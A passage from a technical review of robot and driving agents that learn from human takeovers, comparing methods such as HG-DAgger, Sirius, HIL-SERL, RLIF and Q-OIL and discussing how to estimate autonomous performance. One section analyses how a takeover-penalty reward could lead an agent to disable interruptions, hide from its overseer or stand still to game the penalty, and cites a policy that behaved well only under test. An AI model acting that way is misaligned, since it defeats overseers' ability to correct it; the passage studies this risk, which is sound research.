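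The team tested the method on a car that had to weave between simulated obstacles on a two-lane road. Every policy started with 10,000 expert actions from ordinary driving, then got about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the on-vehicle test, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, while plain imitation had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of test data limits the statistical significance of these results.

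The 10,000 initial actions matter because an agent trained only on takeovers would learn mostly how to recover. Each takeover begins in a state the expert considers unsafe and ends once the car is safe again, so it shows how to get back into the lane but not how to drive along it. The imbalance grows as the agent improves. In the final round, the expert supplied fewer corrections because the car rarely needed them.

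Kelly and colleagues also let the expert's policy depend on the full state, while the learner's depends on a more limited observation. This difference can favour imitation over value learning. In the variant of the kerb example where the overseer sees cars that the sensors miss, every logged Push earned 1, the same as Wait. A value learner therefore has no reason to stop pushing, and a robot that still pushes on 80% of visits averages −0.6 at the kerb. A robot that imitates the takeovers always Waits and earns 1. Imitation works here only because Wait is right whether or not a car is coming. If the overseer swerved left or right depending on the hidden car's position, the robot could not tell which way to swerve.

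### Reweighting steps by type

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, object to HG-DAgger discarding the agent's steps. Retraining without them can change the agent's behaviour everywhere, including where it already worked. The new policy then makes different mistakes, in states where nobody has yet demonstrated a correction.

Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), imitates both the human's steps and the agent's. Each training batch takes half its samples from human-controlled steps and half from agent-controlled ones. Imitating the agent's steps keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that it still reaches the states where corrections are available. The human steps get extra weight because they tend to occur at bottlenecks, such as fitting a coffee pod into a machine, where only a precise sequence of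 movements works. In simulated threading and coffee-making tasks, where operators steered the arm by moving a smartphone, IWR outperformed the other methods for learning from interventions. Policies trained on the intervention data also did better than those trained on the same number of samples from full demonstrations.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refine this scheme in a system called Sirius. They divide the data into four classes and set the share of each class in training:

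- Human interventions make up 50%.
- Pre-intervention steps, the 15 steps before each takeover, make up 0%.
- Initial human demonstrations keep their actual share of the data.
- The robot's other steps make up the remainder.

Each step's weight is its class's chosen share of the training data divided by that class's actual share of the log. Suppose a log contains 10% interventions, 10% pre-intervention steps, 20% demonstrations and 60% other robot steps. The weights are then 5, 0, 1 and 0.5. IWR would also give interventions a weight of 5, but it would give every other step 0.56, which would cut demonstrations from 20% of the training data to 11%.

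Liu and colleagues justify the division by "the rule of importance sampling". The division correctly converts one mix of classes into another, but the target mix is chosen by hand. No policy would produce a log with 50% interventions and no steps before them. A true importance weight, π/μ, would recover the behaviour of the agent acting alone. The table shows the results of imitating the kerb log under each of the three sets of weights, at g = 0.9, with no demonstrations and a pre-intervention window of one step.

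| Step | Number per hundred episodes | Importance weight | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes Long | 50 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Robot takes Short, no takeover follows | 14 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Robot takes Short, takeover follows | 36 | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Robot pushes | 4 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Robot waits | 10 | 0.217 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Overseer makes it wait | 36 | 0.217 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
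| New policy's share of Short | | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| New policy's share of Push at the kerb | | 80% | 3% | 4% |
| New policy's autonomous value | | 0.0 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The importance weights reproduce the old agent, which is useful for evaluating it but not for improving it by imitation. The heuristic weights give a better policy because this overseer is right to intervene. Sirius does worse than IWR here because it deletes most of the examples of choosing Short, even though Short followed by Wait is the best route.

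On a real robot, the steps before a takeover are more likely to be mistakes. The operator in the Sirius experiments took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions, during which the robot continued its mistake. At the kerb, the overseer reacts instantly, so the step before the takeover was not a mistake. The right window therefore depends on the operator's reaction time, and a window that is too long deletes good approaches.

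### What the Sirius experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a column and hanging up a tool, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. Each method went through three rounds of deployment and retraining, with each deployment lasting until the new intervention steps amounted to a third of the original demonstration steps. They report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware. The share of steps under human control also fell more with Sirius than with IWR.

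In tests on the first round of simulated data, success was highest when interventions made up 50% of the training mix. Removing the special treatment of any one class lowered success. Human steps were also valuable when storage was limited. When storage was capped at 500 episodes and those with the fewest interventions were deleted first, results matched or beat those from keeping everything, even though the cap left only 15% of the data for the nut task.

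The evidence for the exact weights is weaker than the evidence for weighting in general. One operator supervised each task. On real hardware, the researchers trained each method once and chose its best checkpoint in short trials before the final 32 trials. The 50% figure came from IWR, and the tests supporting it used the same two simulated tasks as the main comparison.

Liu and colleagues also trained implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only for logged actions, on the data collected with Sirius. They gave it a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for intervention steps and −0.25 for pre-intervention steps, and it did much worse than Sirius. They attribute this to the data, in which every episode ends in success because the human steps in when needed. With only a reward for success and no discounting, every logged action would have a value of 1, so the values wouldn't distinguish a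 mistake from the correction that followed it.

### How HIL-SERL stores and samples human steps

HIL-SERL, the baseline in several of the studies above, uses human segments as experience. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning buffer collects data during training. Steps under human control go into both buffers, while the agent's steps go only into the reinforcement learning buffer. Each training batch takes half its samples from each buffer.

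The value loss is standard, with the next action drawn from the agent's own policy. The policy maximises the estimated value plus a term that rewards randomness, with no term for imitating the human. The reward is 1 if a trained image classifier labels the task complete and 0 otherwise. Human skill therefore affects how soon the agent encounters a success, but the policy isn't trained to copy clumsy corrections.

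Equal sampling changes the mix of states considerably. If h is the human share of the reinforcement learning buffer, the human share of each batch is (1 + h)/2. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,000 steps and training has added 20,000, of which 4,000 were under human control:

| | After 20,000 training steps | After 60,000, with no further takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of the reinforcement learning buffer | 20% | 7% |
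| Human share of a batch | 60% | 53% |
| Chance of drawing a takeover step, relative to an agent step | 4.3 times | 11 times |

At least half of each batch is still human data after the overseer stops intervening, and each takeover step gains weight relative to the agent's steps as training continues. If values are stored in a table, this weighting affects only the speed of learning, but a neural network fits values best in states near the demonstrations and recoveries. The policy also improves mostly in those states, because its loss averages over the same batches.

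The extra weight can bring back bias from takeovers. In the earlier example, the network could not distinguish the roadway from the pavement, and takeovers had already raised its estimate for both from −0.6 to 0.84. If the overseer keeps control of the robot on the pavement after a takeover, those steps enter both buffers. With no demonstrations, the roadway then makes up only 4% of a batch and the estimate rises to 0.92.

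Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because this causes the network to overestimate values, particularly early in training. A likely reason is extrapolation error, since the data for these states then contain only the human's successful actions. If the human instead makes short corrections and the robot has to continue alone, the data also include the outcomes of the robot's own actions in these states.

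### What HIL-SERL achieved

The experiments covered assembling computer parts, furniture and a car dashboard, as well as handing over objects, fitting a timing belt, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip and flipping an object in a pan. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, usually over 100 trials. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt.

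The imitation baselines averaged 49.7%. In ten of the twelve individual tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger, trained with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions. The other two, Jenga and flipping, used plain imitation of demonstrations because interventions were impractical. HG-DAgger alone averaged 54.2%. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the baselines. Discounting rewards finishing sooner than the human did, which imitation does not.

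Luo and colleagues also varied the human data and the algorithm on three tasks. DAPG is a reinforcement learning method that pulls the policy towards demonstrated actions.

| Method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| DAPG, 200 demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

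Corrections were essential for the first two tasks, even with about ten times the usual number of demonstrations. The agents without corrections had no human-controlled segments, so they only approximate an agent that discards such segments. The two middle rows use the same number of demonstrations, and comparing them suggests how an imitation term can hurt performance, though the algorithms also differ in other ways. DAPG did worse on two tasks but better on the dashboard, where the agent without imitation never succeeded.

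The perfect scores may not carry over to other laboratories. When Lin and colleagues ran HIL-SERL as a baseline for UniIntervene++, it averaged 83.67% across their five tasks, with scores ranging from 75% on towel folding to 90% on inserting a USB plug.

### Labelling every correction as good

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation with learning from experience in a large vision-language-action model. Its training method, RECAP, collects autonomous episodes with occasional human corrections and fits a value function to the returns of all the data. It then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected in that state. The policy learns to imitate all the data, with an extra input that marks each action as good or bad according to its advantage. At deployment this input is always set to good.

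Amin and colleagues keep mistakes in the training data with a negative label, whereas Sirius removes the steps before a takeover. They prefer labels to advantage-based weights because weighting discards much of the data or gives it almost no influence on training.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, explains that human corrections get the positive label regardless of their estimated advantage. The method therefore treats human actions as good targets by default and evaluates only the agent's actions by their results.

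At the kerb, the exemption makes no difference when the overseer is right, because the advantage test would label every Wait as good anyway. If Push instead earns 1.5, the average logged return at the kerb is 1.04. When actions with an advantage above zero count as good, the four surviving Pushes are good and the robot's ten Waits are bad. Without the exemption, the overseer's 36 Waits would also be bad and the new policy would always Push, whereas with it those Waits count as good and the new policy pushes on 10% of visits.

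The value function has the bias described earlier for values fitted to logged returns. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy estimator would be better in principle, but they found theirs simple and highly reliable. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the labelling rule contributed.

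### Checking imperfect corrections

If some corrections are poor, comparing the data with a small set known to be good can help. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish trusted episodes from the main dataset. If the classifier gives an episode probability d of being trusted, the episode's weight is d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2. The policy then imitates the weighted data.

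If the classifier is accurate, this is a true density ratio, because the target is the distribution of trusted episodes. The cap of 2 avoids bias only if at most half the data are bad. In simulated locomotion tasks, the method kept over 80% of its performance on clean data when up to 60% of the data were deliberately corrupted.

Pandian and Baheri designed the method for sabotaged or faulty datasets, but a single takeover episode can contain both a robot's mistake and the human's rescue. Because the method gives each episode one weight, the two would count equally. Weighting segments separately would avoid this, but the trusted set would then have to include good recoveries. If it contained only smooth demonstrations, the classifier would learn to reject recoveries because they start in unusual states.

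Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, check corrections against rewards instead, and assume that both may be wrong. A person looks at recorded segments and marks a better action where they see one. The loss for each correction a_L is

max_a [Q(s,a) + l(a_L,a)] − Q(s,a_L),

where l is 0 for the corrected action and a fixed margin for all others. It falls to zero once the corrected action is rated above every alternative by at least the margin. Training first fits these corrections and then adds ordinary value losses based on the imperfect reward. During the second stage, the agent's own best actions serve as substitute labels in states that nobody has corrected.

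Suppose a person corrects Push to Wait, but the rewards favour Push. If the squared value errors for both actions and the correction loss have equal weight, the agent follows the correction when the reward gap is below 1, even if the correction is bad. With a margin of 0.1 and rewards of 1.5 for Push and 1 for Wait, the value estimates settle at 1.2 for Push and 1.3 for Wait, so the agent Waits. If Push earned 3, they would settle at 2.5 and 1.5, and the agent would Push despite the correction.

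In Atari games and simulated highway driving, Jiang and colleagues found that the combination matched human preferences better than baseline methods and could overcome several kinds of imperfect correction. The robot never carries out these corrections, so they have no observed outcomes. A takeover is more informative because the log records what happened after the human acted.

### Should corrections be targets?

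In Sirius, weighted imitation beat a value-based method on the same data, which is the main evidence for treating human-controlled segments as demonstrations. HIL-SERL, the main evidence for treating them as experience, beat HG-DAgger by a wide margin. The two results are compatible because the data differ. Sirius learns from deployments in which the human prevents every failure, so the outcomes vary too little for a value function to learn much from them. HIL-SERL lets the agent fail during training and uses a classifier to score the outcome.

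The comparisons also omit the strongest baselines. HIL-SERL's imitation baseline discards the agent's steps. IWR and Sirius were designed to fix that weakness, but Luo and colleagues tested neither. Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with offline value learning but not with an agent that learns online from its own failures.

Luo and colleagues expect the advantage of reinforcement learning to grow as corrections get worse, and they consider worse corrections more likely on complex tasks. Their results fit this expectation, since HG-DAgger reached 95% when clipping a cable into place but 2% on the timing belt, which required two arms to work together. However, they did not measure the quality of the corrections, so task difficulty alone could explain the difference.

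Teegavarapu and colleagues found in a human study that corrections were rated below full demonstrations, and they conclude that corrections should guide exploration rather than serve as strict targets. Their policy loss still includes an imitation term for human actions, with an adjustable weight λ.

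## Using the takeover itself as a training signal

The methods so far learn from what the human did while in control. The decision to take over is also informative because it shows that the human thought the agent was doing badly. In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Imitating the driver teaches the car to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid such situations.

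Methods that use the takeover as a training signal keep the gate's influence on the data and learn from it, so the values they learn are not estimates of the autonomous value.

### A penalty on the step before a takeover

RLIF replaces the task reward. The step before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0, including the steps under human control. A standard off-policy algorithm then trains on all the data. The learned values satisfy

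Q(s,a) = −p(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)],

where p(s,a) is the probability that a takeover follows action a in state s. They predict how many takeovers the agent will cause, with later ones discounted.

The kerb example shows why it matters which step gets the penalty. The overseer there blocks a Push before the robot carries it out, so the step before the takeover is the choice of Short. We could instead record the blocked proposal and penalise that. At g = 0.9, the two versions give these values:

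| Action | Penalty on the previous step | Penalty on the blocked proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 0 | −0.9 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Short | −0.72 | −0.72 at first, 0 once the robot always Waits |
| Long | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing the previous step teaches the robot to take Long, but not how to behave at the kerb. Penalizing the proposal can teach it to Wait, but Short and Long then have the same value, although Short earns 1.0 and Long earns 0.6. This happens because takeovers provide no information about choices to which the overseer never objects.

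The placement matters less on the robot arm that Luo and colleagues used, because the arm received ten commands a second, which made neighbouring steps very similar.

### What the RLIF bound guarantees

The theory assumes the value-based gate described earlier, in which takeovers are likely only when the agent's action is worse by more than a margin δ. The overseer judges actions by the values of a reference policy, π_ref, which may be better than the human policy. The theory also assumes that the human's own actions never fall outside the margin.

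Write J for a policy's expected return when it acts alone under the true reward, and π* for the best policy. Luo and colleagues prove that

J(π*) − J(learned) ≤ min[J(π*) − J(π_ref), J(π*) − J(π_H)] + δε / (1 − γ).

Here ε is the share of states in which the learned policy's action differs from the human's or from the reference policy's, whichever share is larger. The corresponding bound for DAgger has the human's shortfall in place of the minimum, so RLIF has the better bound when people judge better than they act.

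The assumption about the human's own actions limits this advantage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, the reference policy falls 2 short of the best possible return and the human falls 60 short. The human's actions are then worse than the reference policy's by 0.58 per step on average, so δ must be at least 0.58. If δ is 0.58 and ε is 0.5, the learned policy falls at most 2 + 29 = 31 short. If ε is 1, the bound is 60, which is no better than the human. Because motor commands are continuous, two policies almost never choose exactly the same one, so ε will usually be close to 1 on a robot.

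### Why random takeovers fail

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated tasks with experts of different skill levels. The scores below are for a two-legged walking robot, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. In the random condition, takeovers did not depend on the quality of the agent's actions.

| Expert's own score | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
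|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

With random takeovers, RLIF and HG-DAgger, which only imitates the expert, both score about as well as the expert. This is probably because random takeovers penalise good and bad agent actions equally often, while human-controlled steps mostly earn 0, so RLIF can raise its reward only by acting like the human. With value-based takeovers, the penalty falls mainly on poor actions, and the RLIF agent far outperforms a weak expert.

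The two conditions differ in more than timing, since value-based takeovers become rarer as the agent improves. In a second experiment, which tests the gate more cleanly, the researchers kept the weak expert and replaced the value function that decided when to intervene. The agent scored 103 when the value function was learned from a strong policy's data, 67 with a middling policy's data and 34 with a poor policy's data.

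The score of 103 therefore depends on an overseer who acts badly but judges very well. It may also depend on ten recordings of a strong walking policy that the researchers initially put in the buffer. Imitating these recordings alone gave a score of 44. In the experiments, unlike in the proof, the gate compared the agent's action with the human's action. A copy of the weak expert would have triggered takeovers only at the background rate of about 5%, so the reward gave the agent little incentive to do better than that expert. The agent probably learned how to do better from the recordings.

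Results on a hopping robot were less clear. With an expert that scored about 15, RLIF reached 108 with value-based takeovers and 75 with random ones, though the random runs varied widely.

The researchers also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance in six rounds, or 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success after seven rounds. These runs show that human takeovers can provide enough information to learn a short task without any other reward. Each episode lasted at most five seconds, so the penalised step was never far from the mistake.

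### High values for human actions, low values for replaced ones

RLIF penalises the agent for a takeover but does not credit the human's response. Proxy-value methods do both by training the value function to assign a high value to the human's action and a low value to the action it replaced. Bootstrapping then carries these values to other states. These methods also use no task reward.

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), published in 2022, did this for simulated driving. Huang and colleagues build on it in HAIM-DRL. For each logged step, their loss is in essence

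[y − Q(s,a)]² + I × [Q(s,a_agent) − Q(s,a_human)],

where a is the executed action and I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The target y is the discounted value of the agent's own next action plus a bonus for randomness, with no reward term. The published formula multiplies Q by ½ inside the square, which is probably a misprint. Taken literally, it would set each value to twice its target.

Proxy value propagation (PVP), from 2023, replaces the difference in the second term with fixed labels. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapt it to real robots. Their value loss adds

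I × {[Q(s,a_human) − B]² + [Q(s,a_agent) + B]²}

to the usual bootstrapped error, again without a reward. They set B to 1. The policy maximises Q and also imitates the human's actions, which the 2023 method did not do.

The next table shows the values each loss gives in the kerb example at g = 0.9. It assumes that every logged step counts equally, that the randomness bonus is left out, and that the robot has learned to Wait.

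| Action | HAIM-DRL | PVP |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| Wait | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Short | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Long | 0 | 0 |

Both losses lead the robot to take Short and Wait, which is the best policy. At g = 1, the HAIM-DRL loss would lower the value of Push without limit, because there would be no executed Push to counteract the decrease, while PVP's label would keep the value at −1.

However, Short ranks above Long only because it leads to a place where a human took control. If Wait earned 0.3 instead of 1, neither loss would change, so the robot would still prefer Short, even though it could earn 0.6 from Long. Proxy values can therefore lead an agent towards takeovers, whereas RLIF trains it to avoid them.

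### Charging the agent for takeovers

To counter this attraction, HACO and HAIM-DRL train another value function that predicts the future cost of takeovers, and the policy tries to keep it low. The cost is

1 − cos(a_agent, a_human),

which compares the direction of the two actions, each a pair of steering and acceleration commands. It is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. Only the first step of a takeover incurs it. The cost ignores the size of the commands, so an agent that brakes gently where the human brakes hard pays nothing if neither steers.

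Huang and colleagues tested variants of this cost, with one training run each:

- Without a takeover cost, the car tended to drive straight at the edge of the road, which brought the human in. It reached its destination in 2% of tests.
- With a fixed cost of 1 for every takeover, the car learned to stand still at the starting point. It also succeeded in 2% of tests.
- With the cosine cost but fewer, longer takeovers, it succeeded in about 40%.

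The full method had an 85% success rate. Single runs can be misleading, but Huang and colleagues note that the earlier work on HACO also found the first two failures.

### What the driving and robot experiments found

One experienced driver supervised HAIM-DRL in the simulator. The agents then drove without supervision on roads that were not used in training. SAC, the first method in the table, is a standard off-policy algorithm trained with a hand-written reward.

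| Method | Steps of training data | Safety violations during training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,780 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 36 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 70 | 61% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 30 | 85% |

The two proxy-value methods, HACO and HAIM-DRL, matched SAC with about 3% of the data and 1% of the violations. The human supplied about 7,800 of HAIM-DRL's 30,000 steps. With three runs each, the difference between the two methods is too small to show that either drives more successfully. HAIM-DRL also penalizes slowing the cars behind, and its main measured advantage is that it disturbed them less often than HACO did, in about 2.3% of cases compared with 3.8%. After 8,000 steps in a second simulator, HAIM-DRL succeeded in 38% of tests and HACO in 35%.

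Peng and colleagues first tested their version in simulation, with a trained driving policy as the overseer. Their version completed more tasks than HACO and needed fewer takeovers than the 2023 version of PVP. They then trained a delivery robot to drive along a corridor using raw camera and depth images. Training took 2,000 steps over 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision. Each result below comes from 20 trials.

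| Corridor task | Imitation | PVP for real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

A four-legged robot trained to follow a person succeeded in every trial, including trials with sharp turns that were not in its training data, where imitation learning always failed.

Plain imitation was the only baseline on the real robots. It was trained on a similar amount of human data but received no corrections of its own mistakes, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the value labels from the benefit of supervising a robot while it learns. HG-DAgger or HIL-SERL would have been a stronger baseline.

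### A bonus that stays where it is earned

Q-OIL keeps the task reward and adds a small bonus b to every human-controlled step. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human corrections were often suboptimal, so they use the bonus to encourage the agent to try similar actions, without treating those actions as correct.

With one value function, or critic, the bonus would flow backwards. The step before a takeover leads to a state where bonuses are available, so bootstrapping would raise the value of the mistake that caused the takeover. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from

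r + γ Q_task(s′,a′),

and the optimistic critic from

r + b × I + γ Q_task(s′,a′).

In both cases a′ comes from the agent's policy. The policy maximises the optimistic critic plus λ times the log-probability of the human actions. Because the optimistic critic uses the task critic's next-state value, a bonus affects only the step that receives it.

The kerb example shows the difference if Long instead earns 1.2, making it the better route, and b = 0.5. Of the 46 logged Waits, 36 carry the bonus, so their average value is 1.39. With one critic, Short also has this value once the robot has learned to Wait, and so ranks above Long. With two critics, Short is worth 1.0 and the robot takes Long. The leak would be worse with longer takeovers, since a single critic adds up the bonuses from every human-controlled step.

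Teegavarapu and colleagues show the same effect in a 20 × 20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the visited squares and the agent got stuck, while with two critics the agent reached the goal. In simulated manipulation tasks, they varied b from 0.01 to 0.5. Success stayed stable with two critics but fell at high values of b with one.

The bonus is also meant to fade as takeovers become rarer and bonus steps make up a smaller share of the buffer. It does fade for actions that the agent repeats on its own, because the new copies carry no bonus. A human action that the agent never repeats keeps its full bonus, though this can raise the action's value by at most b.

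### How Q-OIL compares with the other methods

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, Sirius, PVP, RLIF and BC+RL, using a simulated human who intervenes when progress stalls. BC+RL, which is Q-OIL with b = 0, combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the human's actions. Q-OIL reached higher success rates with fewer steps. Its lead was largest when the simulated human was least skilled, and most of the methods did well when the corrections were perfect.

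In the runs with human supervisors described earlier, Q-OIL again did best, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. These runs did not include Sirius or PVP, so the comparison with those two comes mainly from runs with simulated overseers. People tended to step in after a stall of several steps, but RLIF penalises only the last of those steps, which may have hurt its performance.

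On a real arm, with one person supervising, the tasks were to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Success was 10 to 50% higher than with the baselines, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks that need two arms:

| | Bag assembly, BC+RL | Bag assembly, Q-OIL | Pouring, BC+RL | Pouring, Q-OIL |
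|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task completed | 0% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Test episodes | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Luck in testing can't easily explain the result for bag assembly, in which the robot puts a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The pouring result is weaker, because a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time even if the two policies were equally good.

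These experiments measure how well each method learns in a short training time. HIL-SERL reached 100% on its own tasks after one to six hours of training, so Q-OIL's advantage may shrink or disappear with more training. Few people took part, nearly all the work was on tabletop manipulation, and the authors name longer tasks in less controlled settings as future work.

### Learning from takeovers or staying indifferent to them

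A safely interruptible agent learns as though nobody will interrupt it again, and an agent trained with Q-learning on the task reward does this. RLIF includes the probability of a takeover in the reward, so even an agent trained with Q-learning will try to avoid takeovers.

An agent can avoid takeovers by acting better, but also by making them less likely in other ways. In the earlier corridor example, an interruption stops the agent half the time unless it presses a button that disables interruptions. Q-learning ignored the button when it learned from the task reward. With RLIF's reward, it would press the button, because the average penalty would be 0.5 for the corridor and zero for the detour to the button.

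The robot can also avoid the penalty by staying out of sight. Suppose it could cross at a second kerb, where a parked van hides it from the overseer. A robot that pushes 80% of the time would expect a penalty of 0.72 for going to the visible kerb and none for going to the hidden one, even though its true value is −0.6 at both. Learning to Wait would also remove the penalty, but the reward doesn't favour that over hiding.

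None of the experiments with RLIF, proxy values or Q-OIL gave the agent a chance to hide or to disable the overseer's controls. The closest evidence is from Langlois and Everitt's oversight task, where evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the supervisor's test but not in the real job. The car that stood still to avoid takeover penalties is a simpler case of the same problem, because it caused few takeovers but was useless.

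The main reply is that fewer takeovers are desirable if people step in because an action is bad, since the agent can then reduce takeovers only by choosing better actions. In one of RLIF's simulated tasks, turning a pen in a robot hand, takeovers became rarer as success rose. An agent that is indifferent to takeovers also needs another source of information about the task. A robot with no reward function, like the delivery robot in the corridor, would learn nothing if it ignored takeovers.

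The reply fails when something other than the quality of the action changes the chance of a takeover:

- The overseer responds to circumstances. In the warehouse example, a human carries the robot inside whenever it rains. RLIF would penalise going out, although the robot did nothing wrong.
- The overseer is too cautious. If Push earns 1.5 and Wait earns 1, but the overseer still stops most Pushes, RLIF teaches the robot to avoid the kerb and take Long, which earns only 0.6. With the penalty on the blocked proposal, the robot would learn to Wait instead of Push.
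- The overseer gets tired. If they stop only 45% of Pushes instead of 90%, the expected penalty for taking Short halves with no change in the robot's behaviour.
- The agent changes. An overseer who spots all of today's mistakes may miss new ones, and training favours whichever mistakes they miss.

The gate in the RLIF simulations had none of these weaknesses. It checked every action against a fixed value function, and the agent could not affect the gate's inputs.

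Q-OIL avoids part of the conflict. Its task critic learns from the task reward and the agent's own next action, so its values, when stored in a table, give the agent no reason to seek or avoid takeovers. The bonus and the imitation term only make the agent more likely to choose the human's actions in the states where the human used them. This separation is less strict with neural networks. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that the network also spreads the bonus to similar steps, and the steps just before a takeover are often among the most similar.

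## Estimating how the agent would perform without takeovers

Before deploying an agent trained by any of these methods, we need to know how it would perform alone. Running it unsupervised and counting failures would measure this directly, but would allow the failures the overseer was there to prevent. We can instead estimate the average return or failure rate that the logged version of the agent would have had if nobody had intervened. The same theory covers both, because a failure rate is the average of a score that is 1 for a failed episode and 0 otherwise.

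### What takeover counts measure

Without takeovers, the agent at the kerb would Push in 40% of episodes. If the overseer catches 90% of Pushes (g = 0.9), 4% of logged episodes contain a Push and 36% contain a takeover. The takeover rate would fall to 18% if the agent learned to propose Push half as often, but also if a tired overseer caught only 45% of Pushes, in which case the agent would be no safer.

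In automated driving, a takeover is called a disengagement, and companies publish their counts, at least in California. Axios argued in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* (2018) that these counts are a poor indicator of performance without context. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) shows that a single count can include very different kinds of takeover. Of 308 disengagements, drivers began 209 by braking, 18 by steering and 15 by pressing the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator suggests impatience more than danger. In the other 66, drivers touched the controls only well before the disengagement or not at all.

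Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, separates disengagements that company policy requires from those made because the operator feared an unsafe situation or disliked the driving. Where company policy always requires a takeover, the gate is 1, and the takeover gives no information about how the software would have performed.

Some public bodies still propose to use disengagement counts. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA), includes them among the metrics for deciding whether a company may move towards driverless service. A company could improve its count by telling its operators to wait longer before stepping in. Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety.

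The team's success rate has the opposite fault, because it counts every rescue as the agent's success. The rate of success without help is also an imperfect measure of the agent, because some help has nothing to do with driving, such as replacing a blown tyre. Aurora reported in 2024 that over 80% of commercial loads on its Dallas–Houston route needed no on-site support, and it never expected 100% for this reason.

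### Deleting takeovers or counting them as failures

One could try to correct the average by deleting every episode with a takeover or by scoring each takeover as a failure worth −1. The table compares these two simple rules in the usual kerb example and in a version where half of all Pushes would earn 1 but the overseer can't tell which ones.

| Estimate | All Pushes fail, g = 0.9 | All Pushes fail, g = 1 | Half succeed, g = 0.9 | Half succeed, g = 1 |
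|---|---|---|---|---|
| True autonomous value | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average of all episodes | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| Takeover episodes deleted | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Takeovers scored as −1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.0 |

Scoring takeovers as failures is right in the first two columns only because every stopped Push would have failed. In the last two, it underestimates the agent because the overseer stopped Pushes that would have succeeded. If −1 is the worst possible return, the rule still gives a lower bound on the autonomous value, which can be useful when that bound is already good enough for deployment.

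### Takeovers as censoring

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient moves away during a trial. They know the patient was alive up to a certain date, but not what happened afterwards. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, calls such a patient censored. The researchers keep the patient in the analysis until the departure and estimate the rest from similar patients who stayed. Deleting the patient would discard what they know, and counting the patient as dead would assume an outcome they didn't observe.

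A takeover censors an episode in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot starts 1,000 trips, each with three stretches of road:

| Stretch | Robot in control at the start | Taken over | Not taken over | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 45 | 5% |
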